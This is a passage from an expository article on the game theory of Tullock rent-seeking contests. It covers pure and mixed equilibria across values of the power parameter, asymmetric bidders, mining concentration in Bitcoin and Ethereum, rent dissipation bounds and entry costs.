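The payoff formula also limits the number of active bidders. Each needs at least a 1 − 1/r chance of winning to avoid a loss, and the chances add up to 1, so at most r/(r − 1) bidders can be active. The maximum is three at r = 1.5 and two at r = 1.8.

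For some values of r, there are equilibria with different numbers of active firms. With three firms, an equilibrium in which one stays out exists whenever r is between about 1.35 and 2. When r is between 1.35 and 1.5, there is also an equilibrium in which all three firms bid the same positive amount. With at least 11 firms and r = 1.1, any number from 5 to 11 can be active. Total spending is 88% of the prize with 5 active firms and 100% with 11.

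Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, found a similar pattern in a broader class of contests. The equilibrium is unique when each further unit of effort adds less to a bidder's score than the one before, as when r is below 1. When each further unit adds more, as when r is above 1, there are typically several equilibria.

### The mistaken solution above r = 2

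When r is above 2, no pure equilibrium exists for any number of bidders. Each active bidder would need a greater than 50% chance of winning, which is impossible if two or more are active. If only one were active, it could reduce its bid and still be certain to win.

The condition for a best positive bid still has a solution, which with two bidders is a bid of rV/4 each. At r = 3, each would bid 75% of the prize's value, so together they would spend 150% of it. In the contest for the 4 million licence, each firm would bid 3 million for an even chance of winning and lose 1 million on average. Some early writers took this calculation as evidence that rent seekers would spend more than the rent was worth, and Millner and Pratt used it as the prediction for an experiment in 1989.

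The mistake is easy to miss because small changes do not reveal it. If one firm bids 3 million at r = 3, the other's expected payoffs are:

| Bid, in millions | Chance of winning | Expected payoff, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.86 |
| 2.5 | 0.37 | −1.03 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 3.5 | 0.61 | −1.05 |

Bidding zero is better than bidding 3 million, even though 3 million is better than any nearby bid and so passes the usual calculus test for a maximum. Zero is the best reply to any rival bid above about 2.12 million.

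### Whole-number bids

In *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993; journal version 1994) showed how two bidders can behave in equilibrium when r is above 2. They began with a contest in which the bids and the value of the prize, Q, are whole numbers. Nobody has a reason to bid more than Q, so each bidder has a finite number of sensible options. John Nash had proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise. Because the two bidders are in identical positions, a theorem by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin guarantees an equilibrium in which both use the same probabilities.

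Let p_y be the probability that a bidder bids y, and let v be its expected payoff in equilibrium. For every possible bid x, the probabilities must satisfy

the sum over y of p_y × x^r/(x^r + y^r) ≤ (v + x)/Q

The left side is the chance of winning with a bid of x, which is p_0/2 when x = 0. The condition means that no bid can earn more than v, and it holds with equality for every bid the bidder uses.

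A bid of Q loses money on average unless the rival is certain to bid zero, and then a lower bid would do better. This leaves Q conditions, one for each bid from 0 to Q − 1. Baye and colleagues write them as a matrix with a row for each of the bidder's own bids, a column for each of the rival's bids, and the bidder's chance of winning as each entry. The probabilities of the bids must also add up to 1, and the resulting system can be solved for particular values of r and Q by linear programming.

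The case r = 3 and Q = 3 is small enough to solve by hand. The possible bids are 0, 1 and 2. A bid of 1 has a 1/9 chance against a bid of 2, because 1³/(1³ + 2³) = 1/9. If the bidders use all three bids, the conditions are

bid 0: (1/2)p_0 = v/3

bid 1: p_0 + (1/2)p_1 + (1/9)p_2 = (v + 1)/3

bid 2: p_0 + (8/9)p_1 + (1/2)p_2 = (v + 2)/3

Subtracting the condition for a bid of 1 from the condition for a bid of 2 gives

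(7/18) × (p_1 + p_2) = 1/3

so p_1 + p_2 = 6/7 and p_0 = 1/7. The condition for a bid of 0 then gives v = 3/14, and the condition for a bid of 1 gives p_1 = 3/7, which leaves p_2 = 3/7.

Each bidder therefore bids 0 with probability 1/7, and 1 or 2 with probability 3/7 each. Its average bid is 3/7 + 2 × 3/7 = 9/7. Together the two bidders spend 18/7 on average for a prize worth 3, so D = 6/7, or about 86%. The mistaken solution would give D = 150%.

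Very coarse bids can produce several equilibria. If r = 3 and the prize is worth only 2 units, both bidders can bid zero, or both can bid 1. They spend nothing in the first case and the full value of the prize in the second. Baye and colleagues proved that in any equilibrium where both bidders use the same strategy,

D ≥ 1 − 2/Q

With Q = 2, the lower bound is zero, which is exactly what the bidders spend when both bid zero.

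The prize always goes to someone, so the bidders' total spending and their two payoffs add up to Q. If v is each bidder's expected payoff, then D = 1 − 2v/Q, and the bound is equivalent to v ≤ 1. If a bidder sometimes bids zero, it wins with that bid only when its rival also bids zero and it wins the coin toss, so v = p_0 × Q/2. If it bid 1 instead, it would beat every bid of zero and have an expected payoff of at least p_0 × Q − 1 = 2v − 1. This cannot exceed v in equilibrium, so v is at most 1. If the bidders never bid zero, comparing their lowest bid with the next whole number gives a lower limit on v.

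If Q = 100, the bidders together spend at least 98% of the prize's value on average. They cannot spend more than 100% on average, because a bidder who expected a loss would bid zero. As the bidding unit shrinks towards zero, the game approaches the continuous contest, where bids can be any amount. Baye and colleagues used this limit to show that, for every r above 2, the continuous contest has an equilibrium in which both bidders use the same strategy and together spend the prize's full value on average.

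### Infinitely many separate bids

The proof by Baye and colleagues did not show how the random bids were distributed in the continuous contest. Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, found that when two equal bidders use the same strategy and r is finite but above 2, they choose from an infinite list of separate amounts. These amounts approach zero, but the bidders choose zero itself with probability zero. In the highest-bid-wins auction, by contrast, the bids are spread evenly over a range.

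The following table gives the four highest bids as shares of the prize, with their probabilities in brackets, from Ewerhart's numerical calculations:

| Power r | Highest bid | Second-highest | Third-highest | Fourth-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.556 (0.887) | 0.072 (0.093) | 0.014 (0.016) | 0.003 (0.003) |
| 3 | 0.601 (0.794) | 0.144 (0.144) | 0.047 (0.039) | 0.018 (0.013) |
| 5 | 0.719 (0.550) | 0.362 (0.196) | 0.215 (0.095) | 0.139 (0.053) |
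| 10 | 0.839 (0.306) | 0.618 (0.161) | 0.480 (0.119) | 0.370 (0.097) |

When r is slightly above 2, a bidder almost always bids about half the value of the prize, which is close to its fixed bid at r = 2. As r rises, the highest bid increases but becomes less likely, and the gaps between neighbouring bids shrink. Ewerhart's calculation starts from an approximation in which the highest bid is r/(r + 2) of the prize's value and has probability 4/(r + 2). At r = 5, this gives a highest bid of 0.714 with probability 0.571, close to the final values of 0.719 and 0.550.

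The average bid remains half the value of the prize throughout, as in the highest-bid-wins auction, although the distribution of bids is very different.

In the contest for the 4 million licence at r = 3, each firm bids about 2.4 million nearly 80% of the time and about 0.57 million another 14% of the time. On average, both bids break even, while a bid of 1.4 million would lose about 90,000. That bid is too low to have a good chance against 2.4 million, and much higher than it needs to be to beat the low bids. Ewerhart describes this loss as a cost of being "halfhearted". In the highest-bid-wins auction, every bid from zero to the value of the prize breaks even, so there is no such cost.

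The proof that the bids are separate relies on the smoothness of the power formula. Against any equilibrium strategy, a bidder's expected payoff is an analytic function of its own positive bid, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. If an analytic function has the same value throughout an interval, or at points that cluster around a positive amount, it has that value everywhere. The payoff cannot be constant, because very large bids lose money, so the bids that give the equilibrium payoff cannot fill an interval or cluster around any positive amount. The argument does not apply to the highest-bid-wins auction, because its win rule jumps when one bid overtakes another.

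There must also be infinitely many bids, since a finite set would have a lowest bid, and no bid can be the lowest. The lowest bid could not be zero, because a bidder could beat a rival's bid of zero with a tiny positive amount. A positive lowest bid would have at most an even chance of winning against any bid the rival might make. At those odds, when r is above 2, the chance of winning is so sensitive to the bid that the bidder would raise it until it made a loss, and would then do better by bidding zero.

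The bids get arbitrarily close to zero, and as they do, their chance of winning also approaches zero. The lowest bids therefore earn almost nothing on average. Since all the bids must have the same expected payoff, that payoff is exactly zero.

Ewerhart also showed that two equal bidders have no other equilibrium with identical strategies when r is 2 or less. With n bidders, an equilibrium in which all randomise in the same way exists exactly when r is above n/(n − 1). With three firms and r = 1.8, therefore, two can make fixed bids while the third stays out, or all three can randomise, in which case none expects a profit.

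The 2015 results did not settle whether the random equilibrium is unique. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) finds the same kind of bidding in a wider class of contests, where two contestants fight several battles, each decided by the power formula, for a reward that depends on how many they win. If both contestants randomise, either both use finitely many positive bids or both use infinitely many that cluster only at zero. If only one randomises, it uses finitely many.

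## What happens when some bidders are stronger than others?

When one of two bidders values the prize more than the other, both make fixed bids at low powers. At intermediate powers the weaker bidder sometimes stays out. Above r = 2 both bid at random, and on average the results are the same as in the highest-bid-wins auction. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, sets out the exact boundaries, which several economists established over about a decade. With v1 greater than v2, they are:

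| Power | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Range if v1 = 2 and v2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r ≤ 1 + (v2/v1)^r | Fixed bid | Fixed bid | Up to about 1.38 |
| Above that, up to 2 | Fixed bid | Fixed bid or zero | About 1.38 to 2 |
| Above 2 | Random bid | Random bid or zero | Above 2 |

The power r appears on both sides of the condition in the first row. The right side falls as r rises, so the two sides are equal at exactly one power. That power is the boundary, and it is close to 2 when the bidders' values are nearly equal and close to 1 when bidder 1 is much stronger.

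### Fixed bids at low powers

A bidder's best positive bid still satisfies b = r × p × (1 − p) × V, as in a contest between equals, but each bidder now uses its own value. If p is bidder 1's chance of winning, bidder 2's is 1 − p, so the product p(1 − p) is the same for both:

b1 = r × v1 × p(1 − p)

b2 = r × v2 × p(1 − p)

The bids are therefore in the same ratio as the values. Putting that ratio into the power formula gives

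p = v1^r / (v1^r + v2^r)

If bidder 1 values the prize at 2 and bidder 2 values it at 1 in the lottery contest, bidder 1 wins two thirds of the time. The bids are 4/9 and 2/9, and the expected payoffs are 8/9 and 1/9.

Wang (2010) points out in *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests* that the two bidders respond to each other's strength in opposite ways. If bidder 2's value rises from 1 to 1.5, bidder 1 raises its bid from 0.44 to 0.49 to defend its lead. If instead bidder 1's value rises from 2 to 4, bidder 2 cuts its bid from 0.22 to 0.16, because bidding an extra unit of money now adds less to its chance of winning.

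These bids are an equilibrium only if bidder 2 does not prefer to bid zero. Its payoff is

(1 − p) × v2 × (1 − r × p)

so p must be at most 1/r. Substituting the formula for p turns this into r ≤ 1 + (v2/v1)^r. Bidder 1 has the better chance of winning, so it still makes a profit when bidder 2 only breaks even.

Suppose that the values are 2 and 1 and r = 1.5, which is just above the boundary. The formulas give bids of 0.58 and 0.29, and bidder 2 would lose about 0.03 on average, so it would do better to stay out. But if bidder 2 always stayed out, bidder 1 would cut its bid to almost nothing, and bidder 2 could then profit by bidding.

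### When the weaker bidder sometimes stays out

Wang found an equilibrium for these intermediate powers. Bidder 1 makes a fixed bid b1, while bidder 2 bids b2 with probability q and otherwise bids zero. Let p now be bidder 1's chance of winning when bidder 2 takes part. The size of bidder 1's bid affects the outcome only in that case, so bidder 1 bids as if the prize were worth q × v1:

b1 = r × p(1 − p) × q × v1

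b2 = r × p(1 − p) × v2

Bidder 2 must also be indifferent between bidding and staying out, which means that its bid equals its expected winnings:

b2 = (1 − p) × v2

The two expressions for b2 agree only if p = 1/r, so b2 = (1 − 1/r) × v2. When both take part, the odds in favour of bidder 1 are then 1/r to 1 − 1/r, or 1 to r − 1. Under the power formula these odds are also (b1/b2)^r to 1, so

b1/b2 = (r − 1)^(−1/r)

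Dividing the first equation by the second shows that b1/b2 also equals q × v1/v2. The probability that bidder 2 takes part is therefore

q = (v2/v1) × (r − 1)^(−1/r)

This equals 1 at the lower boundary and falls to v2/v1 at r = 2. Wang derives it for bidders with different costs competing for the same prize, using the ratio of costs in place of the ratio of values.

For values of 2 and 1, the equilibrium changes with r as follows:

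| Power r | Bid of bidder 1 | Chance that bidder 2 takes part | Its bid when it does | Bidder 1's overall chance of winning | Payoff of bidder 1 | Payoff of bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1.38 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0 |
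| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

Above the boundary, bidder 2 takes part less often as r rises but bids more when it takes part. Bidder 1's bid depends on r and v2 but not on its own value, v1. If v1 doubled to 4, bidder 1 would bid the same amount and bidder 2 would take part half as often.

This pattern cannot continue above r = 2. Bidder 1 can always make a tiny bid, which wins whenever bidder 2 stays out. Compared with this, its equilibrium bid adds q × v1 × 1/r to its expected winnings and costs q × v1 × (1 − 1/r). The extra winnings cover the cost only if r is at most 2.

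A higher power never helps bidder 2, whose payoff falls from half its value at r = 0 to zero at the boundary. The effect on bidder 1 depends on how much larger its value is than bidder 2's. At r = 0 bidder 1 wins half the time and spends nothing, so it earns v1/2, while at r = 2 it earns v1 − v2. It therefore prefers r = 2 to r = 0 if its value is more than twice bidder 2's. With values of 2 and 1, it earns 1 at both powers, but its payoff dips to about 0.89 between them. Wang shows that if bidder 1's value is at least about 2.72 times bidder 2's, its payoff rises with r throughout the range of fixed bids.

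Wang could not rule out other mixed equilibria at powers above the boundary. Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, ruled them out for powers up to 2 by proving that two unequal bidders have only one equilibrium in that range. Feng and Lu (2017), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in two-player asymmetric Tullock contests with intermediate discriminatory power*, also studied uniqueness in the intermediate range.

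### Above r = 2

*Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) shows that contests under a wide class of win rules have an equilibrium with the same payoffs as an auction in which the highest bid wins. For the power formula, this class includes every r of 2 or more. Wang uses their technique to build the equilibrium for two unequal bidders from the equilibrium for two equal bidders.

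Imagine a contest in which both bidders value the prize at v2. They have an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy and expect no profit. In the unequal contest, let bidder 1 use that strategy, and let bidder 2 use it with probability v2/v1 and otherwise bid zero. If W(x) is the chance that a bid of x beats the strategy, the payoffs from a positive bid of x are

bidder 2: W(x) × v2 − x

bidder 1: (v2/v1) × W(x) × v1 + (1 − v2/v1) × v1 − x = W(x) × v2 − x + (v1 − v2)

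Bidder 2 is in the same position as in the contest between equals, so it breaks even on every bid it uses. Bidder 1's payoff is the same expression plus a constant, so the same bids are best for it, and it earns v1 − v2.

At r = 3 with values of 2 and 1, bidder 1 draws its bid from the list of separate bids that Ewerhart calculated for equal bidders. Bidder 2 stays out half the time and otherwise draws from the same list. Bidder 2 wins a quarter of the time, and the average bids are 1/2 for bidder 1 and 1/4 for bidder 2, as in the highest-bid-wins auction.

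Other equilibria with different payoffs may also exist. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2015) gives conditions under which every equilibrium has the same payoffs and expected total bids as the highest-bid-wins auction. Sahm reports that r above 2 is enough for this to hold with two bidders and the power formula.

Two unequal bidders, like two equal ones, must sometimes bid arbitrarily close to zero, because the argument that rules out a positive lower bound on bids does not depend on the bidders' values.

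A bid close to zero wins only when the rival bids exactly zero. The bidders cannot both bid zero with positive probability, because either would then gain by bidding slightly more. At most one can therefore expect a profit. Ewerhart, in *Elastic contests and the robustness of the all-pay auctions*, proves this for a broad class of contests in which a bidder who knew its rival's bid would either exceed it or stay out.

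Let z be the probability that bidder 2 bids zero. Bidder 1's payoff is z × v1, and bidder 2's is zero. Averaging the condition for a best bid over all bids shows that both bidders spend, on average, the same fraction k of their values. A bidder's chance of winning is its payoff plus its average bid, divided by its value. Bidder 1 therefore wins with probability z + k and bidder 2 with probability k. These add up to 1, so k = (1 − z)/2.

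To find z, let each bidder copy the other:

- If bidder 2 used bidder 1's strategy, it would win half the time and pay k × v1 on average. This cannot be profitable, so v2/2 ≤ (1 − z) × v1/2.
- If bidder 1 copied only bidder 2's positive bids, it would pay v2/2 on average. It would win whenever bidder 2 stayed out and half the time otherwise. This cannot earn more than z × v1, so (1 − z) × v1/2 ≤ v2/2.

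Together these conditions give 1 − z = v2/v1. Bidder 1 therefore earns v1 − v2 and bids v2/2 on average in every equilibrium. Bidder 1 cannot be the one to stay out, because by the same reasoning it would have to take part with probability v1/v2, which is above 1.

Raising the stronger bidder's value can increase or decrease total bids, depending on the power r. *A nested contest* (Amegashie, 2012) gives the total in the lottery contest as v1 × v2/(v1 + v2). If v1 rises from 2 to 4 while v2 stays at 1, this total rises from 0.67 to 0.80, because bidder 1 raises its bid by more than bidder 2 lowers its own. When r is 2 or more, the same change lowers the expected total from 0.75 to 0.63, because bidder 2 stays out more often. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) shows that this decline in the highest-bid-wins auction depends on assuming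 that the bidders know each other's values.

The pattern of three ranges also depends on the power formula. Amegashie studies a contest in which one of two judges will decide, and the bidders do not know which. One judge always chooses the highest bid, and the other draws the winner as in a lottery contest. Let λ be the probability that the precise judge decides. Two equal bidders have no pure equilibrium for any λ above zero, but unequal bidders have one if λ is at most

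(v1 − v2)² / (3v1² + 2v1v2 + 3v2²)

For values of 2 and 1 this limit is 1/19. At λ = 0.05 the bids are 0.42 and 0.21, which are 5% below those in the lottery contest. Bidder 1 wins if the precise judge decides, and a small change in either bid would not affect that. Bidder 2 could bid just over 0.42 to win when the precise judge decides, but its payoff would fall from 0.106 to 0.103. For some intermediate values of λ there are several equilibria with different payoffs, and only some match those of the highest-bid-wins auction.

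### Many unequal bidders in the lottery contest

With r = 1 there is a simple solution for any number of bidders. Let B be the total of all bids. An extra unit of money raises bidder i's chance of winning by (1 − p_i)/B, so at its best positive bid

v_i × (1 − p_i) = B

which gives p_i = 1 − B/v_i. A bidder whose value is no higher than B cannot gain by bidding. Writing v* for the total, every bidder's chance of winning is

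p_i = max(1 − v*/v_i, 0)

These chances must add up to 1. A higher v* lowers the chance of every active bidder, so only one v* meets this condition. It is both the sum of the bids and the value that a bidder must exceed to take part. If m bidders are active,

v* = (m − 1) / (the sum of 1/v_i over the active bidders)

To find the active bidders, we start with the two highest values and calculate v*. As long as the next bidder's value is higher than v*, we add that bidder and recalculate v*.

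Two bidders with values of 2 and 1 give v* = 2/3. A third bidder with a value of 0.6 would stay out, but one with a value of 0.9 would take part. Total bids would then rise to about 0.77, and the three would win with probabilities 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. In the highest-bid-wins auction, the bidder with a value of 0.9 would never bid.

The solution also has an interpretation as an optimisation problem, which Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis discovered in 2004 and Garimidi and colleagues explain. The equilibrium chances are the ones that maximise the sum of

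v_i × (p_i − p_i²/2)

subject to adding up to 1. Each term rises more slowly as p_i grows, so the sum has a single maximum. The number v* is the gain in this sum from having slightly more probability to share out. The approach also works when the value of a share of the prize rises less than in proportion to the share.

Since weaker bidders take part, the prize often goes to someone who values it less. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the winner's average value is always at least 75% of the highest value. To see where this number comes from, suppose that one bidder has a value of 1 and faces a very large number of rivals with a value of v. The threshold v* is then close to v, so the strong bidder wins with probability 1 − v, and the winner's average value is

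(1 − v) × 1 + v × v

The lottery's efficiency is lowest at v = 1/2, where it equals 75%. The corresponding limit in the highest-bid-wins auction is about 84%, so the lottery can allocate the prize less efficiently, although it keeps more bidders active.

### Concentration in Bitcoin and Ethereum

Nick Arnosti and Matthew Weinberg used this solution in 2022 to study how many operators, known as miners, would stay active in Bitcoin. As Garimidi and colleagues describe the model, each miner chooses how much hardware to run, and miner i pays a cost c_i for each unit, including electricity. Dividing the block reward by c_i gives its value in units of hardware, so the threshold for values becomes a maximum cost c*. A miner's share of the computing power is

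max(1 − c_i/c*, 0)

Every active rival j must have a cost c_j below c*, so miner i's share is at least 1 − c_i/c_j. Garimidi and colleagues state this bound for all rivals, but it can fail for inactive ones. For example, if two miners have a cost of 1 and a third stays out because its cost is 1,000, the first two each hold half the market, while the bound applied to the third would require each of them to hold at least 99.9%.

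The bound means that a miner whose costs are 10% below those of any active rival holds at least 10% of the computing power, however many miners there are. For example, if 99 miners have a cost of 1 and another has a cost of 0.9, the lower-cost miner holds about 10.8% of the computing power, twelve times the share of each other miner, which is about 0.9%.

Arnosti and Weinberg also consider a long list of miners with costs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, where miner i has a cost of i/(i + 1). The maximum cost c* is about 0.88, which lies between the costs of the seventh and eighth miners. Only seven are active:

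| Miner | Cost per unit | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 43.2% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 24.3% |
| 3 | 0.750 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.833 | 5.3% |
| 6 | 0.857 | 2.6% |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.6% |

The bound alone guarantees the lowest-cost miner at least 1 − (1/2)/(7/8) = 3/7 of the market, or about 42.9%. This result assumes that each miner can expand at a constant cost. A miner with only a limited supply of cheap electricity would have a smaller share.

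The threshold can also show when no bidder will dominate. In Ethereum, another digital currency, operators called validators lock up money for a chance to add the next block. They pay similar costs but differ in how much they can earn from a block, for instance by choosing the order of trades. Suppose that at least k rivals can each earn a fraction γ or more of what the best validator earns. The best validator's share is largest when there are exactly k rivals and each earns exactly that fraction. The formula for v* then gives it a share of

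1 − γk/(k + γ)

Bahrani and colleagues proved this upper limit in 2024, according to Garimidi and colleagues. If ten rivals are at least 90% as good as the best validator, no validator holds more than about 17.4%.

Ethereum's validators can also auction the work of assembling a block to specialist builders. Because builders compete, being chosen is worth nearly the same to every validator, which keeps validators' shares close to equal. Differences in skill then affect the market for builders instead. Garimidi and colleagues reported in 2025 that three builders produced 96% of Ethereum's blocks.

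### Many unequal bidders at other powers

When r is below 1, the first small amount a bidder spends has a very large effect on its chance of winning, so every bidder takes part. The equilibrium is unique by Cornes and Hartley's result. Fu and Wu note in *On the Optimal Design of Biased Contests* (2019) that contests of this general kind typically have no explicit formula for the bids, though the bids can be calculated numerically.

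At r = 0.5 the condition for a best bid simplifies to

p_i = v_i / (v_i + K)

where K is the number that makes the chances add up to 1. With values of 2, 1 and 0.6, K is about 2.21 and the bidders win with probabilities 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. The weakest bidder, which would stay out of a lottery contest, wins about a fifth of the time.

When r is between 1 and 2, there can be several equilibria, and the strongest bidder does not always compete. Suppose three firms value a licence at 4.4, 4 and 4 million, and r = 1.5. In one equilibrium, the two weaker firms bid 1.5 million each and the strongest stays out. If the strongest firm also bid 1.5 million, it would win a third of the time and lose about 33,000 on average. Any other positive bid would also lose money on average. In another equilibrium, the strongest firm bids about 1.64 million, one of the weaker firms bids about 1.49 million, and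 the other stays out. As with equal bidders, the outcome depends on which firms everyone expects to compete.

When r is at least 1 + (v2/v1)^r, where v1 and v2 are the two highest values, there is an equilibrium in which only the two strongest bidders take part. The second-strongest bidder cannot make a profit against the strongest. A weaker bidder would value the prize no more and have to beat both of them, so it could not profit by joining. With values of 2, 1 and 0.9, the third bidder wins 15% of the time in the lottery contest, but it can stay out in equilibrium when r is 1.38 or higher.

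When r is at least 2, this equilibrium has the same payoffs as the highest-bid-wins auction, whatever the number of bidders. Other equilibria may exist, as they do in that auction when several bidders share the second-highest value. Ewerhart's work on elastic contests shows that at most one bidder can expect a profit in any equilibrium, which limits how much the equilibria can differ.

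## How much of the prize is spent in winning it?

In equilibrium, equal bidders together spend no more on average than the prize is worth, whatever the power and however many compete, though they often spend more in a single play. In some other models average spending does exceed the prize, but the bidders misjudge their chances, enjoy risk or care about beating their rivals.

### Tullock's puzzle

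Richard Posner argued in 1975 that competition for a monopoly uses up the entire monopoly profit. Tullock thought this overstated the spending, because lobbyists often seem to spend far less than the rents at stake. Yet his own model appeared to allow total spending above the value of the prize, which is what the formula for equal bids gives when r is high.

*The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, 1999) quotes Tullock's recollection of the discovery: "I astonished myself". Tullock also recalled that the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected the paper on the ground that a competitive market could not produce such a result.

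The journal was right about average spending. The formula fails at high powers because each bidder would do better by bidding zero, and the same observation leads to a general proof. Let P_i be bidder i's overall chance of winning and E_i its average bid. A bid of zero costs nothing, so in equilibrium no bidder can expect less than nothing:

P_i × v − E_i ≥ 0

Adding this up over all the bidders, whose chances of winning sum to 1, gives

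v − (expected total bids) ≥ 0

so D is at most 1. Baye and colleagues proved this for two bidders in 1994, having called an earlier draft "No, Virginia, There is No Overdissipation of Rents". They noted that the proof does not depend on the power formula. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, give the same argument for any number of bidders. If the bidders' values differ, their expected total bids are at most the average value of the winner, and so at most v1.

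The sum also shows that 1 − D is the share of the prize that the bidders keep as profit. This share can be large when bidders are unequal. Suppose two firms in a lottery contest value a licence equally, but one gets ten times as much influence from each unit of money. By Cornes and Hartley's formula, each firm spends about 8.3% of the prize, so D is about 0.17. The stronger firm wins ten times out of eleven, and its expected profit is most of the prize's value.

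The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Bidders can stay out at no cost, and lose nothing if a rival wins.
- They choose the strategy that is best for them.
- They know their true chances of winning.
- They do not enjoy risk.

The proof does not require bidders to be risk neutral. Bidders who dislike risk would also reject any gamble that loses money on average, so the bound holds for them too.

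### Overspending in a single play

Bidders who randomise can together spend more than the prize is worth in some plays and less in others. When two bidders compete in the highest-bid-wins auction for a prize worth v, each draws its bid uniformly between 0 and v. If one bids x, the total exceeds v when the other bids more than v − x, which happens with probability x/v. The average of x/v is one half, so their combined bids exceed the prize's value in half of all plays.

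In the contest for the 4 million licence, the two firms together spend 5.33 million on average when they overspend and 2.67 million otherwise. In many of the plays where they overspend, one firm still makes a profit. For example, if the bids are 3 million and 2 million, the higher bidder gains 1 million and the other loses 2 million.

With three bidders who all use the same strategy, each draws its bid from G(x) = √(x/v), so the square root of x/v is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Calling these square roots s, t and u, the total stays within the prize when

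s² + t² + u² ≤ 1

The points that satisfy this condition fill an eighth of a ball of radius 1, which has a volume of π/6, or about 0.52. The bidders therefore overspend about 48% of the time. For n bidders, the chance that they do not overspend is

((n − 1)/n) × Γ(n/(n − 1))^(n − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As n grows, this tends to about 0.56.

| Number of bidders | Chance that total bids exceed the prize |
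|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.44 |

Baye and colleagues found this fall from 0.50 to 0.44. It applies only to the equilibrium in which all bidders use the same strategy. If two compete and the others stay out, the figure remains 0.50.

Overspending can be more frequent at a finite power. In Ewerhart's figures for two bidders at r = 3, each bids about 60% of the prize's value nearly 80% of the time. Both do so in about 63% of plays, and together they then spend about 120% of the prize. In all other plays they spend less than the prize. At r = 2.5 they overspend in about 79% of plays, but by only 11%. The bidders break even on average, although an observer who saw only a few such contests might conclude that they were irrational.

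### Waste and transfers

Baye and colleagues use their example of a public utility to work out how much of the spending is a loss to society. Several firms lobby for the monopoly, a consumer organisation lobbies for prices equal to marginal cost, and the regulator sides with whoever lobbies hardest.

A monopoly would earn a profit of T, so each firm values winning at T. It would also cause a deadweight loss of H, the benefit lost because high prices deter some customers. Consumers would lose both amounts, so they value winning at T + H.

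This is a highest-bid-wins auction with one strong bidder and several equal rivals. The consumers' expected payoff is (T + H) − T = H, and the firms break even. The winner's value is T + H if the consumers win, and H less than that if a firm wins. Subtracting the bids must leave the total payoff of H, so on average

T + H − (deadweight loss) − (total bids) = H

The expected deadweight loss and the expected bids therefore add up to T in every equilibrium, so if all lobbying is waste, the social cost is T.

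Now suppose that only a fraction w of each bid is waste and the rest reaches the regulator as a bribe. The expected social cost becomes

(deadweight loss) + w × (total bids) = T − (1 − w) × (total bids)

When w is below 1, equilibria with higher bids have a lower social cost, because the consumers win more often in them. With T = H = 1, the values are 2, 1 and 1 if two firms lobby, and the costs are:

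| Share of lobbying that is waste | Social cost if one firm is active | Social cost if both firms use the same strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.276 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Society is better off with only one active firm unless all lobbying is waste.

Lobbying by the consumers reduces the social cost even when it is pure waste. If only the firms lobbied, they would spend a total of T and one of them would always win the monopoly, so the social cost would be T + H, or 2 in this example. When the consumers lobby too, the cost is 1. This reduction can't be seen from D alone, because D leaves out the effect of the decision on everyone else.

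### Entry and its costs

When r is at most 1, D approaches r as the number of equal bidders grows. At r = 0.5, for example, the bidders together never spend more than half the prize, however many compete.

Cornes and Hartley argue that this calculation leaves out part of the cost. If only a few firms compete, something must be keeping the others out, and this is often the cost of entering, for example by opening an office or preparing an application. They study contests in which r is at most 1 and firms pay a fixed cost to enter before they choose their bids. Firms keep entering as long as they expect the contest to repay this cost.

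In a lottery contest with n entrants, each expects to gain v/n² before subtracting its entry cost. If entering the contest for the 4 million licence costs 10,000, twenty firms enter, because 4 million divided by 20² is 10,000. They bid a total of 3.8 million and pay 0.2 million to enter, so together they spend the full value of the licence.

With r = 0.5 and the same entry cost, the firms bid less, so many more of them enter, 200 in all. They bid 1.99 million in total and pay 2 million in entry costs. Lowering the power halves total bids, but the firms spend nearly all of the saving on entry costs.

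When entry is expensive, firms can keep some profit because the number of entrants must be a whole number. If entry costs 300,000 in the lottery contest, three firms enter and a fourth would make a loss. Together the three bid 2.67 million and pay 0.9 million to enter, which is 89% of the prize. The unspent share shrinks towards zero as the cost of entry falls.

Differences between firms also matter less when there are many firms. Suppose that some firms value the licence at 4 million and others at 3 million. In the lottery contest, four of the stronger firms bid 3 million in total, which keeps every weaker firm out. With four or more strong firms, then, all the firms that bid value the licence equally.

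Even with entry costs, rational bidders do not spend more in total than the prize is worth on average, because a firm that expects a loss can stay out. The limit is lower if firms decide at random whether to enter, since sometimes none of them do. If three firms each enter half the time, the prize goes unclaimed in one case out of eight, so their combined bids and entry costs cannot exceed 87.5% of its value on average.

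### Overconfident bidders

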